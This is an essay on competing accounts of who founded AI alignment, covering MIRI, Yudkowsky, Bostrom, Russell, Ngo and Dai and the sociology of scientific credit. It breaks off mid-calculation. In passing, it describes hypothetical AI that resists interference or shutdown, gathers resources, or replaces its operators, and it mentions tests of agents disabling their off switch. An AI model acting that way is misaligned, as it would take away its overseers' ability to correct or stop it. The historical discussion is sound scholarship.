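# What is at stake in accounts of who founded AI alignment

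## Competing accounts of how AI alignment began

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines it a little more broadly, calling a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which could be a person, an institution or all of humanity. The basic difficulty is that a written goal tends to leave out part of what its writer wanted, so a capable machine may achieve the goal in a way nobody would have chosen. Alignment researchers look for ways to train, check and correct machines to prevent this. Their work is part of the wider field of AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI generally and whose boundary is disputed. Much of the early interest came from people worried about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction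 or a comparable permanent loss.

The term "alignment" dates from about 2014, but the worry behind it is much older. Several groups claim or receive credit for starting the work.

### The people and organisations

The rationalist community is the network that grew around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson had started, and in 2009 Yudkowsky used them as the initial material for a new forum, LessWrong. Many alignment researchers now gather and publish there.

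The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it through the forum LessWrong, according to the institute's review of 2009, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

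Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its early members concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed four focus areas for the movement, one of which, the long-term future, included AI safety. Effective altruists have since become a main source of money for AI safety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, describes them as a small part of global health and animal welfare but the dominant part of AI safety. Their best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

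Three university centres come up repeatedly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2013, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. The field also has independent researchers, who belong neither to a university nor to a company that builds AI and often live on personal grants or non-profit salaries. The two groups are not always clearly separated. Most histories pair Bostrom, who held a post at Oxford, with Yudkowsky, an independent researcher.

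### Four accounts

One account starts with scientists who wrote when computers were new. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, "to take control". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that such machines work faster than people can follow, so their owners may notice a mistake too late to intervene. A bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles. A machine that learns strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules could pursue a win on points even at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener therefore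 advised owners to make certain, before starting such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want. Good (1966) added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a better one and leaves human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. As Gizmodo noted, people who quote the passage usually drop that proviso, and they also drop the paper's opening line, in which Good held that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

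One account of the field's origins begins with the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000. By MIRI's own account, the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a machine human values would be a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research to that problem. He set out a framework for "Friendly AI" in 2001, and in 2004 proposed that a powerful AI should carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. Bostrom gave the best-known illustration in 2003, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who interferes, because interference means fewer paperclips. His book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas together in 2014, and Brundage (2015) judged it in a review to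 be markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. It calls Yudkowsky, its co-founder, "a founding researcher" of the field on its page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, while his publisher, Penguin, calls him "the founder" in its listing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Writers outside the institute give similar accounts. Transformer traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky's work, and Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

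The university account centres on Russell and the years from about 2013 to 2016. It persuades people largely because Russell co-wrote the standard textbook for AI students, which is how Conn (2016) introduces him in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In 2014, according to *Mocking AI Panic*, Russell joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in publicly warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. A conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on research priorities followed in January 2015. Russell signed the letter, as did Peter Norvig, the textbook's other author. CHAI followed in August 2016 with its own research idea, that machines should learn what people value by watching them. Russell said that having designers specify the values instead "would probably be a disaster", in a statement that Popular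 Science quoted in *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots*. One can tell this story with hardly a mention of the Singularity Institute. When Russell and Allan Dafoe defended Bostrom's book that November, they credited Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. Still, there were connections. The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook already cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI, according to Timelines Wiki, and most of the new centre's money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years.

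Machine learning researchers can date the field's start later still, to 2016, when work began in earnest on the kind of system that companies were building. Neural networks had improved quickly since 2012, and researchers could now run experiments, whereas earlier writers had reasoned about machines that did not exist. The usual landmark is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a set of small simulated worlds that tested, among other things, whether a program would disable its own off switch. The leading learning algorithms of the day did badly. Other researchers asked how people could supervise a machine whose work is too hard for them to check. They proposed splitting a task into pieces small enough for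 a person to judge, and having two models argue against each other in front of a human. Burden et al. contrast this newer work with the largely theoretical work before 2014. Some of the people had been involved earlier, however. Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, had helped launch the research project AI Impacts in 2014 with funding that came through MIRI.

### What "founded" can mean

People who give these accounts could agree on nearly every date and still disagree about who founded AI alignment, because they differ over what a person has to do to found a field.

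If giving the first warning is enough to found the field, the credit goes to the early scientists or to someone before them. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and both Turing and Wiener referred to him. To stop at Turing, a historian has to exclude warnings from people who weren't scientists.

An argument takes more than a warning: it needs premises, and steps that lead from them to the danger. Wiener had one, which combined the speed of machines with the incompleteness of the purposes people give them. Good had another in 1970, when he explained why an off switch might not help. The machine could recommend its own operators, recommend good pay for them, and later replace them with robots. The arguments of the 2000s are more general. Steve Omohundro in 2008, and Bostrom after him, held that a machine with almost any goal has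 reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with whatever it is trying to do. If founding means giving a systematic argument of this kind, Bostrom and Yudkowsky have the stronger claim. Burden et al. draw the line there: they file everything before 2000 under speculation and date more rigorous reasoning from Yudkowsky's institute. Somebody who finds Wiener's four pages rigorous enough will not accept that division. (Burden et al. do not discuss Wiener in their main text, or Russell.)

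The history of organisations is simpler to trace. In 1970 Good called for an association to consider ultraintelligent machines and the safeguards they would require, and the Singularity Institute opened thirty years later. Because the Institute initially set out to hasten AI, its starting date as an alignment organisation depends on whether one counts from its opening or from when it changed that aim.

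Technical results are harder to settle because people disagree about what counts as one. Some would accept mathematics, which gives MIRI an early candidate in a 2015 workshop paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on the difficulty of designing a shutdown button. For those who want experiments on systems that learn, the relevant work is the machine learning research from 2016 onward, and the latest of the four accounts has the best case.

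The university account is strongest on acceptance. The two computer scientists who wrote the standard textbook signed the open letter of January 2015, and Soares, who worked at MIRI, later called the Puerto Rico conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. CHAI then gave the subject a research centre under a leading computer scientist. But machine learning researchers may consider a programme accepted when others in their field build on it, which again favours Amodei and colleagues. Acceptance may also have come later than any of these dates. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe".

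Perhaps the field had no founder. Muehlhauser came close to this view in 2012, when he concluded that the ideas had not come from "a Few Great Men" but had changed gradually as they passed from person to person. There is also some evidence of independent discovery. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of advanced AI at length in a 2004 book, and MIRI later judged that he had probably reached his conclusions without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Under Muehlhauser's post, another forum member, Wei Dai, asked how such history was useful to people who wanted to know what to do next. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce unwarranted hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently.

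### What depends on the answer

Muehlhauser's reasons were practical, as are those of most people who tell a founding story. One such reason is to gain standing, the right to be heard on what the problem is and what to do about it. MIRI claims to have been first, then immediately gives its judgement that the alignment problem is not on track to be solved and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development. Readers who accept that MIRI was first have some reason to take its judgement more seriously.

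Funding is also at stake. Open Philanthropy justified its grant to Berkeley partly by the benefits of "establishing AI safety research as a field". A funder with that aim has to judge whether a field already exists and who could build one.

The founding story also affects the reputation of the rationalists and the effective altruists. If alignment is largely their creation, its growing acceptance reflects well on them, but critics who distrust them can use the same history to argue against the research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had felt the kind of suspicion one feels toward someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

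Academic recognition is a narrower issue, involving citations, academic jobs and places in textbooks. It concerns both university researchers whose older work newcomers overlook and independent researchers who first published their ideas on a forum without peer review.

Quarrels over credit may have kept university and independent researchers from working together. But slow journals, the price of computing power and a preference for colleagues they already know could keep the two groups apart even without such quarrels.

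## What founding stories do for a research field

Once scientists publish a discovery, anyone may use it, and they keep only the recognition that it was theirs. In "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton used this point to explain priority disputes, which are disagreements over who had an idea or result first. He found them throughout the history of science, including Newton's long quarrel with Leibniz over the calculus. Merton doubted that vanity was the main cause, because some of the people involved were otherwise modest, and friends with nothing to gain often fought harder than the discoverers. He concluded that they were defending an institutional rule of science, that scientists should produce original work and receive recognition in return. Even onlookers therefore object when a discoverer gets no credit.

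The title of founder is part of this reward. Merton listed many scientists known as the "father" of some science, and he noticed that a field could make room for several. Robert Boyle was the father of chemistry, Joseph Priestley of pneumatic chemistry, Lavoisier of modern chemistry and Willard Gibbs of physical chemistry. An adjective can make room for several founders in AI alignment too. Transformer traces *modern* alignment to Yudkowsky, so somebody else could have founded an older kind.

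Recognition also tends to go to people who already have it. Merton described this in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have receive more. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told the sociologist that they got too much of the credit for work done with unknown colleagues. He also retold a story in which a committee of the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh as the work of a crank when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning he had written it. Merton suspected that a similar process, on a larger scale, concentrates money and talent in a few places. His own article is an example of the effect, since he conceded in 1973 that Zuckerman should have been its co-author. In alignment, a well-known professor may get the credit for an idea that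 an obscure forum member posted first, and on the forum itself Yudkowsky may get credit that belongs to a commenter.

### What the competition for credit is good for

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that the desire for credit can help a research community by spreading its members across competing methods. As an invented example, suppose nine people are working on a problem. One method has a 60% chance of solving it and another has a 30% chance. Only one of the two can be right, and extra workers don't change either method's chance. If all nine choose the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. But suppose each person wants the credit, and everyone on the winning method has an equal chance of getting it. With all nine on the better method, each has less than a 7% chance of credit, while the first to switch would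 have a 30% chance. People keep switching until six are on the better method and three on the worse. Each then has a 10% chance of credit, nobody gains by switching, and the community's chance of success has risen to 90%.

In "The Role of the Priority Rule in Science" (2003), Michael Strevens asked why the first discoverer should get all the credit when a runner-up may have done equally good work a month later. He answered that society gains almost nothing from a second discovery of the same thing, so crediting only the first matches reward to benefit. The rule also draws more researchers to the stronger of two programmes than a rule that credited every success would, because those on the weaker one get nothing if the stronger one succeeds first, even if their own would have succeeded too. Strevens argued that this allocation is better when second successes are worthless.

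Both arguments give people in alignment a reason other than pride to care about credit. People who take up an unpopular subject give up a safer career partly in the hope of getting a large share of the credit later. If latecomers get it instead, others have less reason to take the risk. But both arguments depend on a single community agreeing on who was first. Researchers who write for LessWrong and those who write for conferences have partly different readers, so two people can solve the same problem and each be recognized by their own group. The priority rule then no longer discourages duplicate work.

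### Who counts as a scientist

It is hard to get recognition from scientists without being regarded as one. Philosophers long looked for a property that would settle who is a scientist, such as Karl Popper's requirement that data could in principle refute a theory. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked what scientists gain from the distinction. They describe science, usually to the public and to politicians, by whichever characteristics set it apart from a rival, a practice he called boundary-work. It can win them authority and jobs, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in research.

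Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when Britain had few paid posts for scientists. His rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy still had authority over explanations of nature, and the government asked them to call national days of prayer against a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall supported a test in which the whole nation would pray for one hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran it. As for the engineers, the writer Samuel Smiles claimed in 1874 that mostly self-educated men "of humble station" had achieved the great things in English engineering without help from natural philosophers or mathematicians. If this founding story was true, the public had little reason to pay for science.

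Tyndall described science differently to each of the two rivals. He stressed that it was empirical and useful when answering the clergy, but emphasized its theory, which he said was the source of inventions, when answering the engineers. Each description fitted some of what scientists did, and Gieryn points out that the choice between them depended on which one justified the claim to authority or resources.

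Both university and independent researchers can draw boundaries of this kind around alignment. Requiring peer review would exclude most of what appears on LessWrong, and requiring a concern with machines far more capable than people would exclude most academic work on machine learning. David Krueger has said that academics used to write alignment off as "very fringe", which suggests that something like the peer-review boundary held for years.

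### How social psychology acquired a founder

A founding story can also set a field's boundaries, since the founder serves as a model of what belongs in it. Psychologists have studied such stories in their own discipline. Hilgard, Leary and McGuire (1991), in *The History of Psychology*, define an "origin myth" as a story that purports to show how past people and events were founders and precedents of a current theory, practice or field. They cite Franz Samelson, who in 1974 examined how Auguste Comte came to be considered the founder of social psychology.

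Comte, a French philosopher who died in 1857, taught that human thought passes through three stages. People explain the world first by theology, then by metaphysics, and finally, in the "positive" stage, by laws established through reasoning and observation. In his historical chapter for the 1954 *Handbook of Social Psychology*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport named Comte as the field's founder.

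Comte was a strange choice of founder. *Social Psychology* (1925) had already noted that he denied psychology a special place among the sciences, although it found a psychological idea at the root of his plan for a rational society. Even his title as founder of sociology was open to question. *Comte and Psychology* (1923) observed that writers called him that more often than anyone else but disagreed about what he had thought and whether he had influenced American sociology at all. Allport based his choice on a further science of the individual, which Comte planned late in life and died before completing.

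Samelson explained Allport's choice of Comte as founder by the period in which Allport was writing. According to *La individualización de la psicología social* (2005), which summarises the argument, Allport believed that social psychology had just entered its positive stage and become a modern science. Naming Comte as the founder made that belief look like historical fact, because the field now seemed to have reached the stage he had predicted. Samelson called the result a false origin myth and an example of Whig history, which treats the past as steady progress towards the present.

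Later editions of the *Handbook*, in 1968–69 and 1985, repeated Allport's story with small changes. *A critical gaze and wistful glance at Handbook histories of social psychology* (Lubek and Apfelbaum, 2000) describes his chapter as the de facto standard history for researchers and their apprentices. A student who learned from it that Comte was the founder also absorbed a view of what social psychology ought to be, and had no particular reason to see that view as one man's opinion.

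Many textbooks now name a different founder, Kurt Lewin, who fits no better. These textbooks mostly teach students to run controlled experiments and compare group averages. Billig points out in *The myth of Kurt Lewin and the rhetoric of collective memory* that Lewin thought this approach belonged to a pre-modern stage of science, an objection the textbooks leave out. One book that defended social psychology as a science gave Lewin a background in physics, though he had studied philosophy. The earlier post-war textbooks in French discussed Lewin's research at length without calling him the founder, while many recent ones give him that title but don't discuss his research. Billig also noticed that authors often write that Lewin "is generally considered" the father of the field, which saves them from identifying who considers him so and who disagrees. They rarely cite a historian for the claim.

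A founding story can be useful and still be true, so its accuracy should be judged separately from its use. Samelson inferred Allport's reasons for calling Comte a founder from how well Comte suited Allport's views, but a person can suit present needs and also deserve to be called a founder. Wiener's warning about badly chosen purposes accurately describes the alignment problem, whatever today's researchers gain by quoting it.

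Graham, Lepenies and Weingart (1983) list purposes of disciplinary histories in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a collection on how disciplines use their histories. These range from glorifying great scientists to identifying a new discipline and justifying a political order, and they class most of them as legitimation. *Why Disciplinary Histories Matter* goes further, holding that every telling of a discipline's past legitimates some traditions above others. That seems too strong if it means that all histories are equally partisan. Hilgard and colleagues distinguish "ceremonial" histories, which defend current theory and practice, from "critical" ones, which are written with little interest in defending them but may still take a stance. Muehlhauser's 2012 history, which expresses doubts about great men, is closer to the critical kind.

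### Where a researcher publishes

Founding stories concern whole fields and institutions. The decision about where to publish usually falls to one or two people with limited time, and a simple model shows how credit enters into it. Take a researcher with a finished result, who can post it on a forum in an afternoon and could also turn it into a paper for peer review. The formal paper pays only if

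(p_paper − p_post) × V > c

Here p_paper is the chance that academics will credit the researcher if the result appears in a formal paper, and p_post is the chance if it appears only as a post. V is what that credit is worth to the researcher, and c is the effort of writing for peer review. V and c must be in the same unit, such as days of work. The model subtracts p_post because the researcher might get the credit without writing the paper.

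All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Researcher | p_paper | p_post | V (days) | Gain from the paper (days) | c (days) | Does the paper pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Independent on a grant | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | No |
| Independent who wants a university job | 0.6 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| The same job-seeker, if academics rarely credit outsiders | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 30 | No |

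Academic credit is worth a lot to the student, who needs papers to get a job, but little to the independent, whose funder reads the forum. A paper takes 30 days to write but is worth only 10 days of work to the independent on a grant or to the job-seeker whom academics rarely credit, so neither writes it. Fair treatment would bring the job-seeker back to formal publication. It would not change the independent's decision, because even if academics were certain to credit the paper and ignore the post, the paper would be worth only 20 days of work.

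In this model, if academics cited forum posts more often, raising p_post to 0.4, the student's gain from writing a formal paper would fall to 20 days and the paper would no longer be worth writing. If they refused to cite posts at all, the gain would rise to 60 days. Academic neglect of forum posts is therefore, by itself, a reason to write formal papers. It drives people away only if academics neglect their papers too.

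The model leaves out a lot, such as the improvements reviewers suggest and some people's sense that publishing is a duty. Many of the reasons researchers give for avoiding journals, such as delay, fit easily into c.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Collaborating is a bigger commitment than publishing, but time and credit matter in both. A joint paper takes time, and the less famous partner may lose the credit to the other, as the Nobel laureates Merton quoted described. If university researchers rarely write papers with independent researchers, disputes over credit may be discouraging them, or the two groups' separate rewards may be enough on their own to keep them apart.

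| Evidence | If disputed credit blocks collaboration | If separate rewards alone keep the groups apart |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers over time | They become rarer after a public quarrel, especially on the topic in dispute | They rise and fall with jobs and funding, whatever the quarrels |
| Independents who join a university | They still struggle to find academic co-authors | They soon write formal papers and find co-authors |
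| Citations | Academics pass over outsiders' formal papers as well as their posts | Academics cite outsiders' formal papers about as often as comparable ones, and miss mainly the posts |
| Academics begin to give outsiders full credit | Joint work increases | Little changes |
| Reasons researchers give | Past slights and fear of losing credit | Time, cost and little use for academic credit |

If a funder paid for help with writing papers, c would fall for everyone and more papers would follow under either explanation, so the increase would not help to decide between them.

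The order of events matters because separation between research groups can itself cause quarrels. Groups that do not read each other's work will rediscover each other's results and then argue about who had them first. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by the computations inside it, has had a quarrel of roughly this kind. Finding a quarrel and few joint papers on the same topic is therefore weak evidence that the quarrel separated the groups, unless joint papers were more common before it began.

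Citations also need careful interpretation, because academics may ignore an outsider's paper without having any opinion about who was first. They may simply distrust the community it came from, as Naomi Saphra's comparison with religious recruiting suggests. That would be boundary-work without a priority dispute. Interviews are limited too, because scientists expect modesty of one another and, as Merton noticed in 1957, those who care a lot about credit often deny it. A lack of complaints is therefore only weak evidence that credit doesn't matter. Both explanations could also be right about different people, with disputed credit deterring those who want a university career and separate rewards deciding the matter for those who don't.

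## Founder claims made by rationalists and effective altruists

In a LessWrong comment in late 2025, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, sorted people in AI safety into four waves by when they arrived. He warned that he was relying on "fuzzy intuitions" and gossip. He called the first wave the founders, meaning the people who set up the field's early institutions and spread its early ideas before about 2015.

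He named eleven. Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman had all worked at the Singularity Institute. Wei Dai and Scott Alexander wrote for LessWrong, and Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson held university posts. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, Holden Karnofsky directed Open Philanthropy's early grants for AI safety, and Geoff Anders led Leverage Research, a small organisation with its own theory of psychology. The "old guard", which included Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, joined or supported these people before 2015. Ngo put himself among the "safety scalers", who arrived between 2015 and about 2020, and called everyone who came later "newcomers".

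Stuart Russell is not on the list of founders or among Ngo's examples of the later waves. The cut-off year partly explains this, since CHAI opened only in 2016. But Karnofsky is on the list, and by Ngo's later account he heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, did not take them seriously for eight years, and made Open Philanthropy's first AI safety grant in 2015. By then Russell had put his name to two public statements on the subject. The list seems to reflect ties to the rationalist and effective altruist networks more than it reflects dates.

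Ngo drew it up because he worried about his own generation. He doubted that the people who came later could have founded the field, and he kept finding that his most insightful conversations were with those who had been there from the beginning. In a related comment, he said he had therefore lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and now tried to reach only the very best.

He also offered less flattering explanations. One was that founders always look brilliant to people who work within their framework, because nobody else can use it as well as the founders can. If so, admirers are judging the founders by standards the founders set, so the founders will do well whether or not those standards are good.

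Earlier that year, in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) had divided the history into three waves, the first running from 2005 to 2013. He argued there that the field needed to think more about politics, and he described the present as the start of something new, whereas in the comment he described it as a decline. Neither division of the history is wrong, but each suits the argument he was making.

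### Why no professor did it

Ngo's comment was part of an exchange with Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* introduces as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography. Dai was puzzled that nobody founded the field until about 2000, even though Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science, had published most of the main ideas in a 1993 essay. Dai himself began to worry about an AI takeover in 1994, when he read one of Vinge's novels as a first-year student. He went into cryptography anyway because he assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on AI safety. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to speed up AI development. Bostrom was still a doctoral student when he became interested. Dai asked why the task had fallen to "a bunch of kids/students" when people with credentials could have taken it up.

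Ngo was not surprised. He thought young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, since older people have more to lose and are more shaped by existing ideas. Dai countered with five fields, including cryptography and game theory, that he said were founded by much more established researchers. He granted that these fields were narrower and more mathematical than AI safety.

Dai's question rests on the premise that nobody with credentials had already founded the field. But Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published his warning, so the premise holds only if founding a field takes more than publishing an argument. A reader who accepts the premise may also give less weight to established scientists' later complaints about how outsiders run the field, on the grounds that those scientists had their chance and missed it. Dai did not say this and left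 the matter as a puzzle.

Dai keeps a list of his firsts on his forum profile. It includes an open-source cryptography library from 1995, which he says he wrote partly out of concern about AI, and a 1998 design for a digital currency that came before Bitcoin. He also claims to have been the first to argue, on a mailing list in 2004 and again on LessWrong in 2011, for pausing AI development because making it safe is technically too hard. He has also cited his record in a debate with Ngo, who complained that his scepticism was too general. Dai replied that it had led him to criticise MIRI's plans when most of LessWrong supported them, and to reject investing in Anthropic when few others did.

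### Who may say that the field has gone wrong

In a 2026 series of essays, Ngo based a much larger argument on the founding. The first essay, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, calls the early rationalist community "a beacon of intellectual clarity". He wrote that its members could reason about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can, at a time when academics in machine learning mostly scoffed at the idea. He also credits them with seeing that a trained system might acquire goals different from the ones its training rewarded, an insight he thinks people now find too familiar to appreciate.

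In his telling, the field then gave up this clarity in exchange for prestige. Its leaders courted Silicon Valley, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded to the warnings by starting OpenAI. Karnofsky sent most of his money to prestigious institutions. Ngo thinks that MIRI's foresight was itself strong evidence of deep understanding, and that a funder who looked for rare big successes would have "funded them to excess".

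The next essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, is about the people who took over. Ngo describes how researchers who had joined OpenAI in the name of safety helped to build its most successful products. They developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Some of them also worked on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, which they expected to make it more honest. ChatGPT grew out of that project. Ngo concludes that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want "can't be trusted with great power", and urges readers to consider this when choosing whom to work for and fund.

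Ngo measures later leaders against the founders and finds that they fall short. The essays also favour agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to have goals and act on them, which MIRI pursued. Ngo now does this research himself. He admitted that he could seem to be promoting his own work, but pointed out that he had dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in the field. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes his list of four current strategies that he expects to repeat the old mistakes. They include persuading the US government to take AGI much more seriously and trusting Anthropic too much.

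Dai objected to the opening praise, and his comment became the most upvoted one under the essay. Ngo had blamed Karnofsky for eight years of misjudgement. Dai replied that MIRI had planned for about as long to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and that more money in 2016 would have paid for this. Ngo asked how Dai knew that the plan was still alive in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's stated plan from about 2013, said he could find no clear retraction, and added that someone who had worked there had told him MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. This is weak evidence about 2016 but decent evidence about the years before. Ngo's better reply was that the plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was theory and MIRI had not built anything dangerous by the time the theory proved too hard.

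If Dai is right, the founders were poor strategists too, so the field did not decline from a time of good judgement. Dai is also on Ngo's list of eleven, as are Karnofsky, whom Ngo blames for much of the damage, and Legg, whose company competes to build AGI. Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. The founders want different things, so advice to trust them is not much use. A paper in agent foundations credits the work of another early contributor for its main result. That contributor wrote in the same discussion that the subject was extremely fun but had little to do with aligning the AI that companies are now building.

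### A history that its first readers corrected

Insiders were already arguing over credit in 2012, when Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, posted his history of AI risk on LessWrong. He apologised for treating Yudkowsky in more detail than Hanson or Bostrom, which he did because he worked with Yudkowsky. The history ended with the organisations and resources the cause had gathered, and a sympathetic reader would probably have concluded that the institute deserved support.

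Several of the first readers thought Muehlhauser claimed too much. One laughed out loud at a section headed with Yudkowsky's name and said this was why outsiders accused the group of worshipping him. Another said that Muehlhauser discussed Yudkowsky's essays as a history teacher might discuss George Washington's battle plans. Muehlhauser had also called the forum's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, some of the most advanced in the world. A commenter told him to stop saying so, and added that a paper he had presented as a summary of the group's results contained only Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser changed "advanced" to "interesting" and corrected his description of the paper.

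A commenter also wanted more credit for Vinge, and asked Muehlhauser to call him a professor of computer science because people dismissed AI risk as science fiction. The request is a small example of what Gieryn calls boundary-work. The post still introduces Vinge as a novelist.

Muehlhauser was in some ways harder on Yudkowsky than the commenters were. He listed more than thirty earlier works, including Russell and Norvig's textbook, that Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length essay on Friendly AI could have cited but mostly did not. As late as 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite, and someone who believes this will naturally think of himself as a founder.

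### The title in public

Outside the forums, the title of founder appears mostly in short descriptions of Yudkowsky. In March 2023 *TIME* published his essay calling for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems, with a note describing him as widely regarded as a founder of the field. Like the similar phrase that Billig noticed about Lewin, the description didn't identify who held this view. It gave readers a reason to hear out a man without a university post who was making an extreme demand. MIRI's own wording is about as cautious, while Penguin, promoting a book, called him "the founder".

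A month before the essay appeared, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given Yudkowsky a different kind of credit, writing on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He thought Yudkowsky might some day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

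The claim about DeepMind has some support. In *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo cites, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel and that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot" to Thiel, although one of Thiel's partners then drove the investment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces Altman's decision to found OpenAI to the writings of the "doomers".

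Altman's tribute was about Yudkowsky's influence and did not address whether he was right to be alarmed. It casts him as a founder of the companies he wants to stop. A reader could take this as a reason to ignore him or to think that the whole effort backfired. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the writer henryaj leans towards the second reading and cites Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings quiet, and pressed the United States to build the weapon only when Germany seemed to be building one. It is much less clear, henryaj argues, that the people who started the AI companies had such a rival.

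(Political opponents of AI safety tell the same story for their own purposes.)

### From early to right

Most of these arguments rest on the inference that people who saw what was coming before anyone else are probably right about what to do now. The best case for it comes from the journalist Dylan Matthews, who once dismissed the effective altruists who worried about AI. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called it extremely obvious that he had been wrong. The people he had met back then had staked most of their careers on a technology that did not yet exist, and several now have great influence over it. Olah "more or less founded" mechanistic interpretability and co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell shapes the personality of Claude, Anthropic's model. The group took this risk while most experts were scoffing, so their forecast is better evidence of insight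 than a safe and popular one.

For effective altruists this also vindicates the movement's turn towards AI, though not all of them accept that. People can be right about what is coming without affecting it, and a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The AI people have been right a lot* argued that AI might have developed in much the same way without effective altruists, in which case the movement could have done more good by sticking to malaria nets.

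There is also a selection problem. Suppose 100 groups with no special insight each make one bold forecast that has a 5% chance of being right by luck. On average, five of them will be right and look prescient. Journalists will ask them how they knew, and hardly anybody will remember the groups that were wrong.

Now suppose that one of the 100 does have insight, which gives it an 80% chance of being right, while the other 99 guess as before. A group that has been right once is then the insightful one with a probability of

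0.8 / (0.8 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

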